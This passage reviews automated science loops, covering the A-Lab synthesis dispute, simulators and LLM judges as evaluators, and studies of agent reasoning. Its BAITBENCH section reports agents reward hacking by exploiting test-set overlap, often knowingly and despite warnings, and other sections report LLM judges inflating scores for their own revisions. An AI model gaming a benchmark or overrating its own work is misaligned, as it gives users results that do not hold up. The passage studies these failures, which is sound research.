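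The second round therefore improved on the first by a measurement that no LLM produced, but the measurement was made on cells in a dish, so it doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients. The experiment also lacked a comparison list of drugs chosen without the first round's results, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for other eye diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration. Robin's new idea was to use them in the dry form for their effect on debris.

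People carried out the experiments and also influenced Robin's interpretation of the results. Its data-analysis agent, Finch, depended heavily on prompts from experts in the field to produce reliable analyses.

### The A-Lab's 17 days

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also automates the laboratory work. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. For each target, it had to find a recipe, meaning a set of starting powders and a temperature.

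Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes per target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, which gives each compound a pattern of peaks. A neural network predicted which compounds were in the sample. Another program then estimated how much of each was present by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted the synthesis as a success and stopped. If none of the first recipes reached that threshold, an active-learning algorithm used the failed attempts to design new recipes.

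The original paper claimed 41 successes. After a correction in January 2026, its title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the figures have changed:

| | As published in 2023 | As corrected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Successes | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none reported | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that made their target | 37% | 30% |
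| Successes from the literature-based recipes | 35 | 30 |

In both versions, active learning improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had zero yield from the first recipes. The literature-based recipes also account for all but six of the successes in both versions. Iteration therefore contributed about a sixth of the successes in the corrected count, and the first recipes produced the rest.

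The supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* details one of these improvements, for the target CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples containing little of the target. At 800 °C, all four formed the same two compounds, a calcium phosphate and an iron phosphate. According to the computed energies, these two had little tendency to combine into the target, because the reaction would release only 8 meV per atom.

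The algorithm then proposed two new mixtures. One took the same route as before. The other formed a different compound at 900 °C, which had a much stronger tendency to react further (77 meV per atom), and this mixture gave a 75% yield of the target at 1,000 °C. The earlier failures had revealed a dead end that the new recipe avoided, so the algorithm was doing more than guessing repeatedly.

The A-Lab also reused what it learned across targets. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from them, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

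But the algorithm could revise only the recipe. When it had tried every distinct route to BaGdCrFeO₆, it recorded a failure, although Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the calculations may have been wrong about the compound's stability. It also could not regrind and reheat a sample. People did this by hand, or used higher temperatures, and reported two of the failed targets as successes.

### The dispute over the X-ray analysis

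Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the analysis soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a full review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined all 43 claimed products, including the two that people had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new when the original paper appeared.

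For 36 of the products, the claim was that the sample consisted mostly of the target. Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of them:

- In 24 cases, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing showed that the atoms were in fact ordered.
- In 18 cases, the fit was so poor that it couldn't establish what the sample contained.
- In 8 cases, the structure used in the fit was different from the predicted one.
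- In 3 cases, the identification was right but the compound was already in the reference database.

The only product without a marked fault was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that active learning had rescued.

The most common error concerns the positions of the atoms. Magnesium and nickel occupy separate, fixed positions in an ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, but share the same positions at random in a disordered one, as in the mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Order would produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 21.1°, but the measured pattern lacked them.

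The spacing of the atoms supports the disordered reading. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide. In a mixture with three magnesium atoms to one nickel atom, the width should be a quarter of the way from the first value to the second, or about 4.203. The structure file for the A-Lab's product gives 4.20311. The sample therefore had the right elements in the right proportions, but apparently not the arrangement that would have made it a new compound.

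For other targets, X-rays could hardly have settled the question. Five of the claimed compounds were relatives of Naples Yellow, and in one of them tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns. Measuring that pattern is like testing 8-10-12 in the 2-4-6 game when the answer would be yes under both rules. Leeman and colleagues argue that a claim to have made a new compound needs evidence that known compounds can't explain the pattern equally well.

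The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed structures that represents every compound as ordered. The A-Lab's software also used these structures to predict each target's X-ray pattern, so the proposer and the evaluator shared the assumption that compounds are ordered, even though the powder and the X-rays were real. The refinement program had also trained on only eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound. It was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between calculated and measured patterns, but a wrong structure can also produce a close match.

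If the software accepts a disordered product as the target, it ends the search and runs no further rounds to find conditions that would order the atoms.

### The reply, the correction and later practice

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he presented more data supporting the syntheses and agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence indicated that the compounds had the right ingredients. That doesn't answer the objection about order, because the disordered Mg₃NiO₄ also has the right ingredients.

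Szymanski and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* just over two years later. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analyzed the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36, and reviewers checked this work. X-ray data alone were inconclusive for the remaining four. They also said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

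Their re-analysis uses better data than the critique by Leeman and colleagues, who had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. The corrected paper reports that no satisfactory fit was possible without the target for any of the 36. But it counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the 36 confirmations don't resolve most of the dispute about novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) later examined 35 of the reported successes and found that 22 have known disordered counterparts. Its software identified the same counterparts as Leeman and colleagues for 16 of them.

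The A-Lab's evidence for better recipes is therefore stronger than its evidence for new materials. The recipe that raised the yield of CaFe₂P₂O₉ from a low level to 75% is an improvement even if someone had already made the compound, as long as the X-ray analysis identified it correctly.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a generative model proposed a compound that chemists had already made, in disordered form, in 1971. The researchers tried to make 34 predicted compounds and obtained three that were ordered, stable according to the calculations and previously unreported. They recommend fitting both ordered and disordered models to the X-ray data. Where the two fit equally well, another kind of measurement is needed to tell them apart, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for such independent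 measurements in future automated campaigns. Measuring a sample's elements would not be enough for a case like Mg₃NiO₄, and for a mixed sample it gives only an average.

Automated analysis has improved, but people still check it. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), a manual review of another laboratory's X-ray patterns found that the software had identified the main compounds correctly but had sometimes missed small impurities or fitted several compounds to a single peak. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) reports that the A-Lab's newer software ranks rival combinations of compounds by how well they fit, and that experts then evaluate the results. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) lists 1,950 automated refinements for a data set of 1,035 A-Lab samples and describes how researchers confirmed or rejected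 the proposed results.

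## Simulators and language-model judges as the test

Many hypotheses have no exact scorer, and a laboratory experiment can take days. Loops therefore often use a simulator or an LLM judge, which can return a result quickly and cheaply. Both can make errors that repeated testing will not remove.

### Random noise and fixed error

Suppose an LLM judge rates the hypothesis "more water raises yield in full sun" three times and gives it 6, 8 and 7 out of 10. These ratings differ because of random noise. Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance of the noise by n, so the average becomes stable after enough repeats.

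Now suppose the judge adds about a point for any hypothesis that names a biological mechanism, whether or not the mechanism is real. Every rating of such a hypothesis includes the extra point, so averaging the ratings does not remove it. This is a fixed error, which favours certain hypotheses every time. The A-Lab's software made a fixed error by treating every compound as ordered, and measuring the same powder again would not have corrected it.

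A simple model shows how fixed error affects a loop that keeps whatever scores well:

score = true quality + evaluator error

Suppose quality and error vary independently across hypotheses, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A hypothesis that scores 3 then has an expected true quality of only 1.5, because quality and error have equal variance and so each contributes half of the score on average. More generally, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the variance of quality and divided by the sum of the two variances.

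If the error were random noise, averaging nine repeats would cut its variance to 1/9, and an average score of 3 would imply an expected quality of 2.7. If the error is fixed, the expected quality stays at 1.5 however often the loop repeats the test.

Selecting for score therefore also selects for error. The table shows what to expect when a loop keeps the top scorer from a group of candidates:

| Candidates | Top score | True quality of the top scorer | Error of the top scorer |
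| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A longer search still finds better hypotheses here, although the score exaggerates the improvement. (Chance patterns in a small data set can inflate the top score in a similar way.)

The outcome is worse when an evaluator has a loophole, as the first polygon scorer did in Tao's example. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a loophole worth 10 extra points. A group of 100 usually contains no such candidate, and the top scorer's expected quality is about 1.6. Increasing the group to 10,000 brings in about ten of them, one of which almost certainly wins, so the top score rises while the top scorer's expected quality falls to about 1.

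### A simulated laboratory for robots

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to check laboratory procedures before real robots carried them out. Its loop revises procedures instead of scientific hypotheses, but follows the same cycle of proposal, test and revision.

The main test case was PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. An LLM turned a plan in English into a list of robot commands, such as moving or sealing a plate of samples. The simulated robots followed the list until something went wrong, for instance when an arm tried to push a plate into a closed machine. The simulator then stopped and returned an error message describing the problem in English. This message was added to the conversation with the LLM, which wrote a new version of the list.

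Five of the six models made the same mistake in their first version. They left out the commands to open two machines, the one that heats and cools the samples and the one that reads the result. The models differed in how they responded to the error messages:

| Model | Simulation runs needed, including the first | Response to errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1 | no errors to fix |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | fixed every instance of the fault at once |
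| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | fixed every instance of the fault at once |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | fixed only the instance that the simulator had flagged |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | fixed only the instance that the simulator had flagged |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | misdiagnosed the first error and introduced new ones |

Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generalized from one failure, while Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed the command in the error message and then hit the same fault on the next machine. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the table gives a single count for each model.

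A model that repairs only what the evaluator flags will leave any error the evaluator misses. Flash-Lite's third version passed every check but left out the step of removing the seal from the plate, which is needed for a correct reading. The simulator checks for collisions, missing plates and movements beyond a robot's reach. It doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, so it would have passed the faulty version every time. A researcher noticed the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and Flash-Lite's fourth version included the step.

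Even an incomplete simulator can find errors that a model misses in its own work. Hsu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan that would put two plates in the same machine, and asked it to review its commands without the simulator. It found the conflict and moved one plate, but this blocked a position that the other plate needed. It fixed that too and reported the program as ready, although the commands still pushed plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way. This was one model on one task, but the simulator catches the kind of errors that the model missed.

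The system also relied on models to find mistakes at an earlier stage, where LLMs wrote the plan in English and revised it up to three times in response to their own or another agent's criticism. The four Claude and Gemini models were each tested in four set-ups, and 15 of the 16 combinations failed to produce a fully correct plan. Some plans got worse because the revisions added redundant steps or changed correct actions. The scoring may be somewhat harsh on these models, because the reference plan was written by GPT-5 (and approved by a biologist) and many of the remaining faults concerned the required format.

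The team also ran a PCR procedure from the system on real robots. The samples containing the target DNA gave a strong signal and the controls did not. This result supports the procedure more directly than passing the simulator does, because it depends on chemistry that the simulator leaves out.

### A simulator that starts from the known answer

Simulating the outcome of a chemical hypothesis is much harder than checking a robot's movements. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOOSE-Chem3*, avoided most of the chemistry by scoring each hypothesis on its similarity to one already known to work. Their simulator, CSX-Sim, consists of prompts to the LLM GPT-4o-mini:

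1. The LLM divides the known hypothesis into its key components, such as a particular salt or a freezing method, and describes what each one does.
2. It gives each component a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and marks some components as critical.
3. It looks for matching components in the new hypothesis and rates each match from 0 to 1.
4. The score is the sum of each weight multiplied by its rating. If a critical component is missing, the score is 0.

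For example, if three components have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and match ratings of 0.8, 1 and 0, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. If the third component is critical, the score is 0 instead.

The design depends on three assumptions. First, any small neighbourhood of similar hypotheses contains at most one dominant hypothesis. Second, hypotheses closer to the best one tend to give better experimental results. Third, real results depart from this pattern because nobody can measure closeness perfectly. For example, a chemist who doesn't realize that an ingredient has a second useful effect may place a good hypothesis too far from the best one. Such a mistake is a fixed error that affects the same hypothesis every time.

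Liu and colleagues checked the simulator, CSX-Sim, against 124 published experimental results covering 30 research questions, with three to six hypotheses for each question. It ranked all the hypotheses correctly for 26 of the 30 questions, compared with 12 for an earlier similarity score. CSX-Sim's average rank correlation was 0.96.

The test was easier than it appears from these figures. In the paper's worked example, about gels that turn body heat into electricity, the known best hypothesis is one of the four the simulator ranks. It matches itself perfectly, so the simulator only has to put the other three in order. The scores were also less accurate than the rankings, with a typical error of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an error of that size, a loop that uses a pass mark could stop too early or too late.

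The team then used the simulator to study how a loop should choose its experiments. For each of 51 chemistry problems, it mixed the known hypothesis with 63 generated alternatives and counted how many simulated experiments a method needed to find the known one. Choosing at random took 32.0 experiments on average, and ranking by the LLM's own judgement, without any results, took 33.3. The team's method, CSX-Rank, took 15.2. It groups hypotheses by what their components do and uses earlier results to choose the next test.

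Feedback therefore more than halved the number of trials, but only when the simulator's scores were accurate. Liu and colleagues distorted the simulator by adding false peaks, dips, flat stretches and sudden drops to the scores. CSX-Rank needed 21.8 trials with mild distortion, 26.6 with moderate distortion and 32.7 with severe distortion. Under severe distortion, the loop still analysed every result and revised its choices, but it did no better than choosing at random. Two simpler versions did worse than random, needing 36.5 and 40.5 trials.

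The comparison also favours CSX-Rank to some extent, because both the method and the simulator are built on the assumption that a hypothesis works through its components. If that assumption failed in a real laboratory, the method would lose some of its advantage. CSX-Sim can't score answers to open questions, because it needs the correct hypothesis first. It is meant to let researchers compare search methods cheaply before using them with real experiments.

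### When the judge has seen the earlier drafts

An LLM judge is easy to use on open questions because it needs no known answer. Two studies from 2024 showed that its scores can drift from human judgement over repeated revisions.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of an LLM scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. This cycle ran five times. Three human annotators scored each essay using the same guide as the LLM, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

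With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. The human scores fell in the last round, while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising on only one part of the scoring guide, grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to score each essay without showing it the earlier drafts and comments. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the cause can't simply be that GPT-3.5 is biased toward its own writing.

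The gap between the judge and the humans also depended on how much history the writer and the judge shared. It appeared when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

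The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. The experiment shows a growing gap between the judge's scores and the readers', but essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the number of false claims grew.

### When a model scores its own revisions

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with clearer right answers. Six LLMs translated sentences into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo. Some also solved mathematics problems or wrote texts that had to include given concepts. Each model criticized and revised its own answer for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if its own score for the answer went up. Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and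 the true score.

Self-bias grew over the rounds. For translation, the researchers mostly estimated true quality with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a correct one. One graduate student also scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations.

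One of the sentences was about mice that were four months old and no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11, where 0 is perfect. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had changed some of the wording but kept the four rats with diabetes. The error had become entrenched, because GPT-4 now scored the translation 0 while the human score was still −11.

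Self-bias can grow without revision. In another experiment, three smaller models each wrote several translations of a sentence and picked the one they rated highest. Self-bias for LLaMA2-7B was 8.8 points with one translation, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. In the worked example above, the top-scoring candidate's error also grows with the number of candidates.

Iteration did help with some things. The translations became more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. In the concept-writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required concept rose from about 2% at first to about 20% by the fifth round. Its estimate of its progress rose faster than its actual progress, which then stopped.

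Translation quality also improved over the rounds, for all three models tested, when Xu and colleagues replaced the model's self-criticism with comments from a separate program that could see the correct translation. The program marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the correction. For the sentence about mice, the human score for GPT-4's translation went from −11 to −2 and then to −1. The models could therefore correct their translations once they had accurate information about what was wrong. An open scientific question has no known correct answer to give such a program.

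Newer models have replaced all those tested in these two studies, and stronger models tended to show less bias in both, so the effect sizes may be out of date. The selection effect still occurs wherever a loop keeps its highest-scoring candidates and the judge's errors stay the same.

### What an Elo gain can show

HypoAgents, the system that revises its most uncertain hypotheses, reports its progress as an Elo rating, a score from chess that is calculated from wins and losses. Each "game" is a comparison in which an LLM decides whether a generated hypothesis or the abstract of a real research paper is better.

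HypoAgents' hypotheses started 98.5 Elo points below the real abstracts and finished 17.8 points above them after 12 rounds, a gain of 116.3. On the standard Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a share of games equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the hypotheses' expected share of comparisons won rose from about 36% to about 53%.

Some of the gain may reflect a low starting point. In otherwise identical runs of 8, 10 and 12 rounds, the first-round ratings were −76.2, −87.7 and −98.5. The planned number of rounds should not affect the first one, so the 22-point gap probably comes from ordinary variation between runs. The 12-round run also had the best final rating of the three, so low starting points don't explain the whole gain.

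Even a reliable Elo gain shows only that the judge came to prefer the hypotheses more often. Duan and colleagues ran no experiments to test the hypotheses, which were all about machine learning. Revisions that make a hypothesis more specific or more like a published paper could raise its rating without making it more likely to be true. The ratings can also differ from other judgments of quality. The paper's case study presents a fifth-round version as a major improvement on a first-round one, although the later version was rated 87 points lower.

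HypoAgents' uncertainty also fell by 0.92 bits over the 12 rounds, though not necessarily because it had found more evidence. Each round starts with the beliefs from the previous round and searches the same fixed library of papers, so a hypothesis that stays unchanged can get credit for the same passages again.

Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability, and the LLM judges the retrieved passages to be 1.2 times as likely under the first as under the second. One update raises the first hypothesis to 55%. Twelve updates on the same passages raise it to 90%, although there is no new evidence. If the LLM's original judgement was a fixed error, repeating the update has turned a small error into high confidence.

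### A reviewer that did not guide the revision

One remedy is to score the final result with a reviewer that had no part in the revisions, because the loop could not have selected for that reviewer's particular errors. Pan and colleagues used such a judge, which saw one essay at a time, and its scores stayed close to the human scores.

A larger case is ScientistTwo, a Google system that takes a problem in AI research, develops and tests ideas, and writes a paper (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). An LLM reviewer criticizes the draft, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and a third agent decides whether the paper is good enough or needs another round. Automated reviewers then score the finished papers. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, gave these papers a higher average score than it gave to papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences.

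Such a score is most informative when it comes from a reviewer that did not also supply the criticism. To measure how far a loop has overfitted to its own reviewer, researchers could have that reviewer and a second reviewer score both the first and final drafts. If the loop's reviewer raises its score by two points and the second reviewer by half a point, most of the apparent gain is specific to the loop's reviewer.

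But an outside reviewer removes only the errors that the two reviewers don't share. Suppose a second reviewer, whose errors have the same variance as the first's, scores the earlier hypothesis that received a 3 and had an expected quality of 1.5. If the two reviewers' errors are uncorrelated, the second reviewer's expected score is 1.5, which matches the expected quality. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected score is 2.25, and if the errors are identical, it is 3. The expected quality is the same in all three cases, so a second high score can look like confirmation when it is partly the same mistake. Adding more reviewers who share that error wouldn't remove it.

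Two LLM reviewers may also share errors for reasons other than similar training text. Their developers may have rewarded them for similar preferences in style, and both may read the same manuscript with no way to check whether its data are sound. Xu and colleagues left open whether models favour the output of other models with similar training or from the same family.

ScientistTwo can also be evaluated by running its code, which produces measurable results on benchmark data. Nam and colleagues report that it improved on the best human method for 86 of 107 problems, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. These results don't depend on whether a reviewer likes the paper, but an agent that works to raise a benchmark score may do so in ways that don't carry over to new data.

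### Shortcuts planted in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts on three machine-learning tasks built from artificial data. An agent had to write a prediction program, score it on a public test set, and keep improving the score until time ran out. The researchers then scored the final program on held-out data.

In two of the tasks, the public test set overlapped with the training data in a way that let a program recover answers instead of predicting them. Those two tasks also had a real pattern that a program could learn without using the overlap. In the third task, the labels were random, so no program could expect to do better than 50% without a shortcut. None of the shortcuts worked on the held-out data.

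Two LLM judges examined each run and decided whether the agent had engaged in reward hacking, which here means raising the public score by a method that does not generalize. Half the runs used a prompt that asked only for the best score. The other half added a rule that warned against leakage, duplication and similar shortcuts. The table gives the share of runs that the judges classified as reward hacking:

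| Agent | Asked only for a high score | Also asked for a valid solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5's low rate is partly misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded some, its rate was 46.8%.

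An agent that takes a shortcut under the first prompt is arguably doing what the user asked, which was to raise the public score. That defence doesn't hold under the rule in the second prompt, yet the average shortcut rate fell by only about six points. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the rule than without it. In a further test, the agents had to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. This barely changed the rate, which was 56.3% with the requirement and 55.6% without it.

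Many agents seem to have noticed the problem. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking showed signs of awareness, such as the agent naming the shortcut or questioning the method. Asking a model whether its result is valid is therefore a weak safeguard when the loop still rewards the score.

The rate also depended on the honest alternative. It was 82.5% and 72.5% in the two tasks with overlapping data but only 16.3% in the task with random labels. In that task, agents often looked at the test labels while comparing models, but the judges did not count this as reward hacking if the final program did not use what the agents had learned.

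The judges could have shared errors of their own, so Prasad and colleagues compared their verdicts with human annotations. They also found no significant sign that the Claude or GPT judge was more lenient towards agents from its own family. A third judge from a different family agreed with each of the first two in more than 93% of runs. These checks are reassuring, but the judges could see each program's score on the held-out data, and a reviewer of a new hypothesis has no such score.

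Those scores separated the runs clearly. In the two tasks with overlapping data, the typical prediction error was about 1.0 higher on the held-out data than on the public test for runs classified as reward hacking, and about 0.01 higher for the others. The check worked because the researchers had removed the overlap from the held-out data. If they had set aside some of the public test rows instead, the overlap would have remained and the shortcut would have produced good scores again.

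## What the loop does after a failed test

Even a reliable evaluator shows only that a prediction failed, so the loop still has to determine why. It may reject a true hypothesis because of a bug in its own code, or keep a false one by wrongly attributing the failure to such a bug.

### Duhem's problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. In the greenhouse, the test of "more water raises yield" also relied on the watering log being accurate. Philosophers call such conditions auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong.

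Probabilities can help to divide the blame. Suppose the hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, the log independently has a 90% chance of being accurate, and nothing else is in doubt. If both are right, the prediction can't fail. If either is wrong, assume that it fails half the time. A failure then changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Before the test | After the prediction fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
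| More water raises yield | 70% | 19% |
| The log is accurate | 90% | 73% |

If the starting figures are swapped, so that the hypothesis starts at 90%, its probability falls only to 73%, and the log is more likely to be at fault. A loop that is too confident in its hypothesis therefore tends to attribute the failure to something else. The remedy is to check the auxiliary assumption separately, for example by comparing the log with a water meter. If the log is accurate, the hypothesis must be false in this simplified case.

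When a test fails, automated systems may wrongly blame either the software or the hypothesis. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have LLM agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. One project needed software for the card game Hanabi, and the coding agent had instructions to avoid an outdated version. When it hit unrelated errors, it blamed the newer version and went back to the old one. The pipeline also initially worked with a single hypothesis per project, and even minor coding errors could make it revise the whole idea. Trehan and Chopra then had it prepare several hypotheses for each idea so that one failure would not end the project.

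### Revisions that predict and revisions that only explain

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. In the early 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and rejected the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position.

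An ad hoc rescue also saves the hypothesis but makes no new testable prediction. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, he contradicted the belief that heavenly bodies are perfect spheres. Lodovico delle Colombe replied that an invisible material filled the valleys, so the Moon was smooth after all. His proposal fitted everything Galileo had seen but gave astronomers nothing new to look for.

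Karl Popper held that scientists should add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes their theory more testable. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to a series of revisions. He called a series progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if it only explains facts already known.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, 2004) explains why a result can be better evidence for a hypothesis that predicted it than for one built to fit it, even if both fit equally well. Someone who builds a hypothesis around known results (accommodation) can keep adding details until it fits even the random noise in them. A correct prediction is evidence that the hypothesis describes a real pattern, because nobody can fit a hypothesis to the noise in results they don't have yet. This advantage is indirect,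 so accommodation may be just as good when there are other reasons to think a hypothesis isn't overfitted, such as its having few adjustable parts.

After a failed test, the revised hypothesis is always made to fit the result that prompted the revision. That result therefore can't count as support for the new hypothesis, which needs a new test.

### A study of 25,000 agent runs

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined how LLM agents handle evidence in eight domains. Four domains mainly required the agent to follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, finding which metal ions were in a solution, and working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning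 how to synthesize a compound, fell in between.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in more than 25,000 runs, using two scaffolds with each model. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. The other scaffold uses a structured format for tool calls.

To study the reasoning, they took a sample of ReAct traces (the logs of individual runs). Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps that stated a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence, made a judgement, changed a belief or committed to an answer. It then drew links between related steps, for instance from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns:

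| Pattern | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and designed no test of it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

One agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. It noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway. Another retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without looking at the list. A third gave the simulation software a directory instead of a file, blamed a simulation error on the heating rate, and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors.

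### Whether the ignored evidence mattered

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored at least some evidence, so a long run can count even if the agent used most of its evidence. Some of the ignored evidence was probably also unimportant. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces in the procedural domains and 60% in the hypothesis-driven ones, yet they performed better in the procedural domains and came close to the maximum score on some guided tasks. If a procedure is going well, the agent may not need to respond to its output.

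An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so the 26% revision figure is not the share of refuted hypotheses that agents gave up. That share would better measure whether failed tests lead to correction. In the examples, agents sometimes ignored decisive evidence, but the headline percentages don't measure how often this happened.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the annotator and one of the models under test, which raises another concern. Ríos-García and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 25 traces. The model agreed with people 95.7% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. This is reassuring, but the sample was small, and an expert had already adjusted the annotation prompts until the output matched the expert's own reading.

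All three models are old by current standards. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude model from September 2025. Among the newer models Xiao and Yu tested, GLM-5 still ignored evidence, but Opus 5 kept its accuracy despite a user's wrong suggestion. So the percentages may not apply to the best current agents.

### Giving agents part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better with part of the work already done. They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed runs. They then started new runs from partway through the saved ones, replaying the earlier reasoning, tool calls and results. Some new runs began after the first step or two, and others one or two steps before the end.

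In the procedural domains, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise performance above the baseline, while steps from failed runs had little effect. In three harder domains (spectra, metal ions and synthesis planning), the first steps of a successful run did not help. Success rose only when the agent received almost all of a successful run, which left it little reasoning to do.

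Good early steps are therefore not enough for the harder tasks. But the experiment doesn't directly test learning from failure, because an agent that is given half of a failed run has to recover from a bad start rather than respond to a clear negative result with a new hypothesis. Seeing the earlier attempt may also anchor the agent to it.

The researchers conclude that better scaffolds can't fix these problems and that training has to change. In their statistical model, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the scaffold. But they compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops, so the result doesn't show whether a scaffold designed to track hypotheses would do more.

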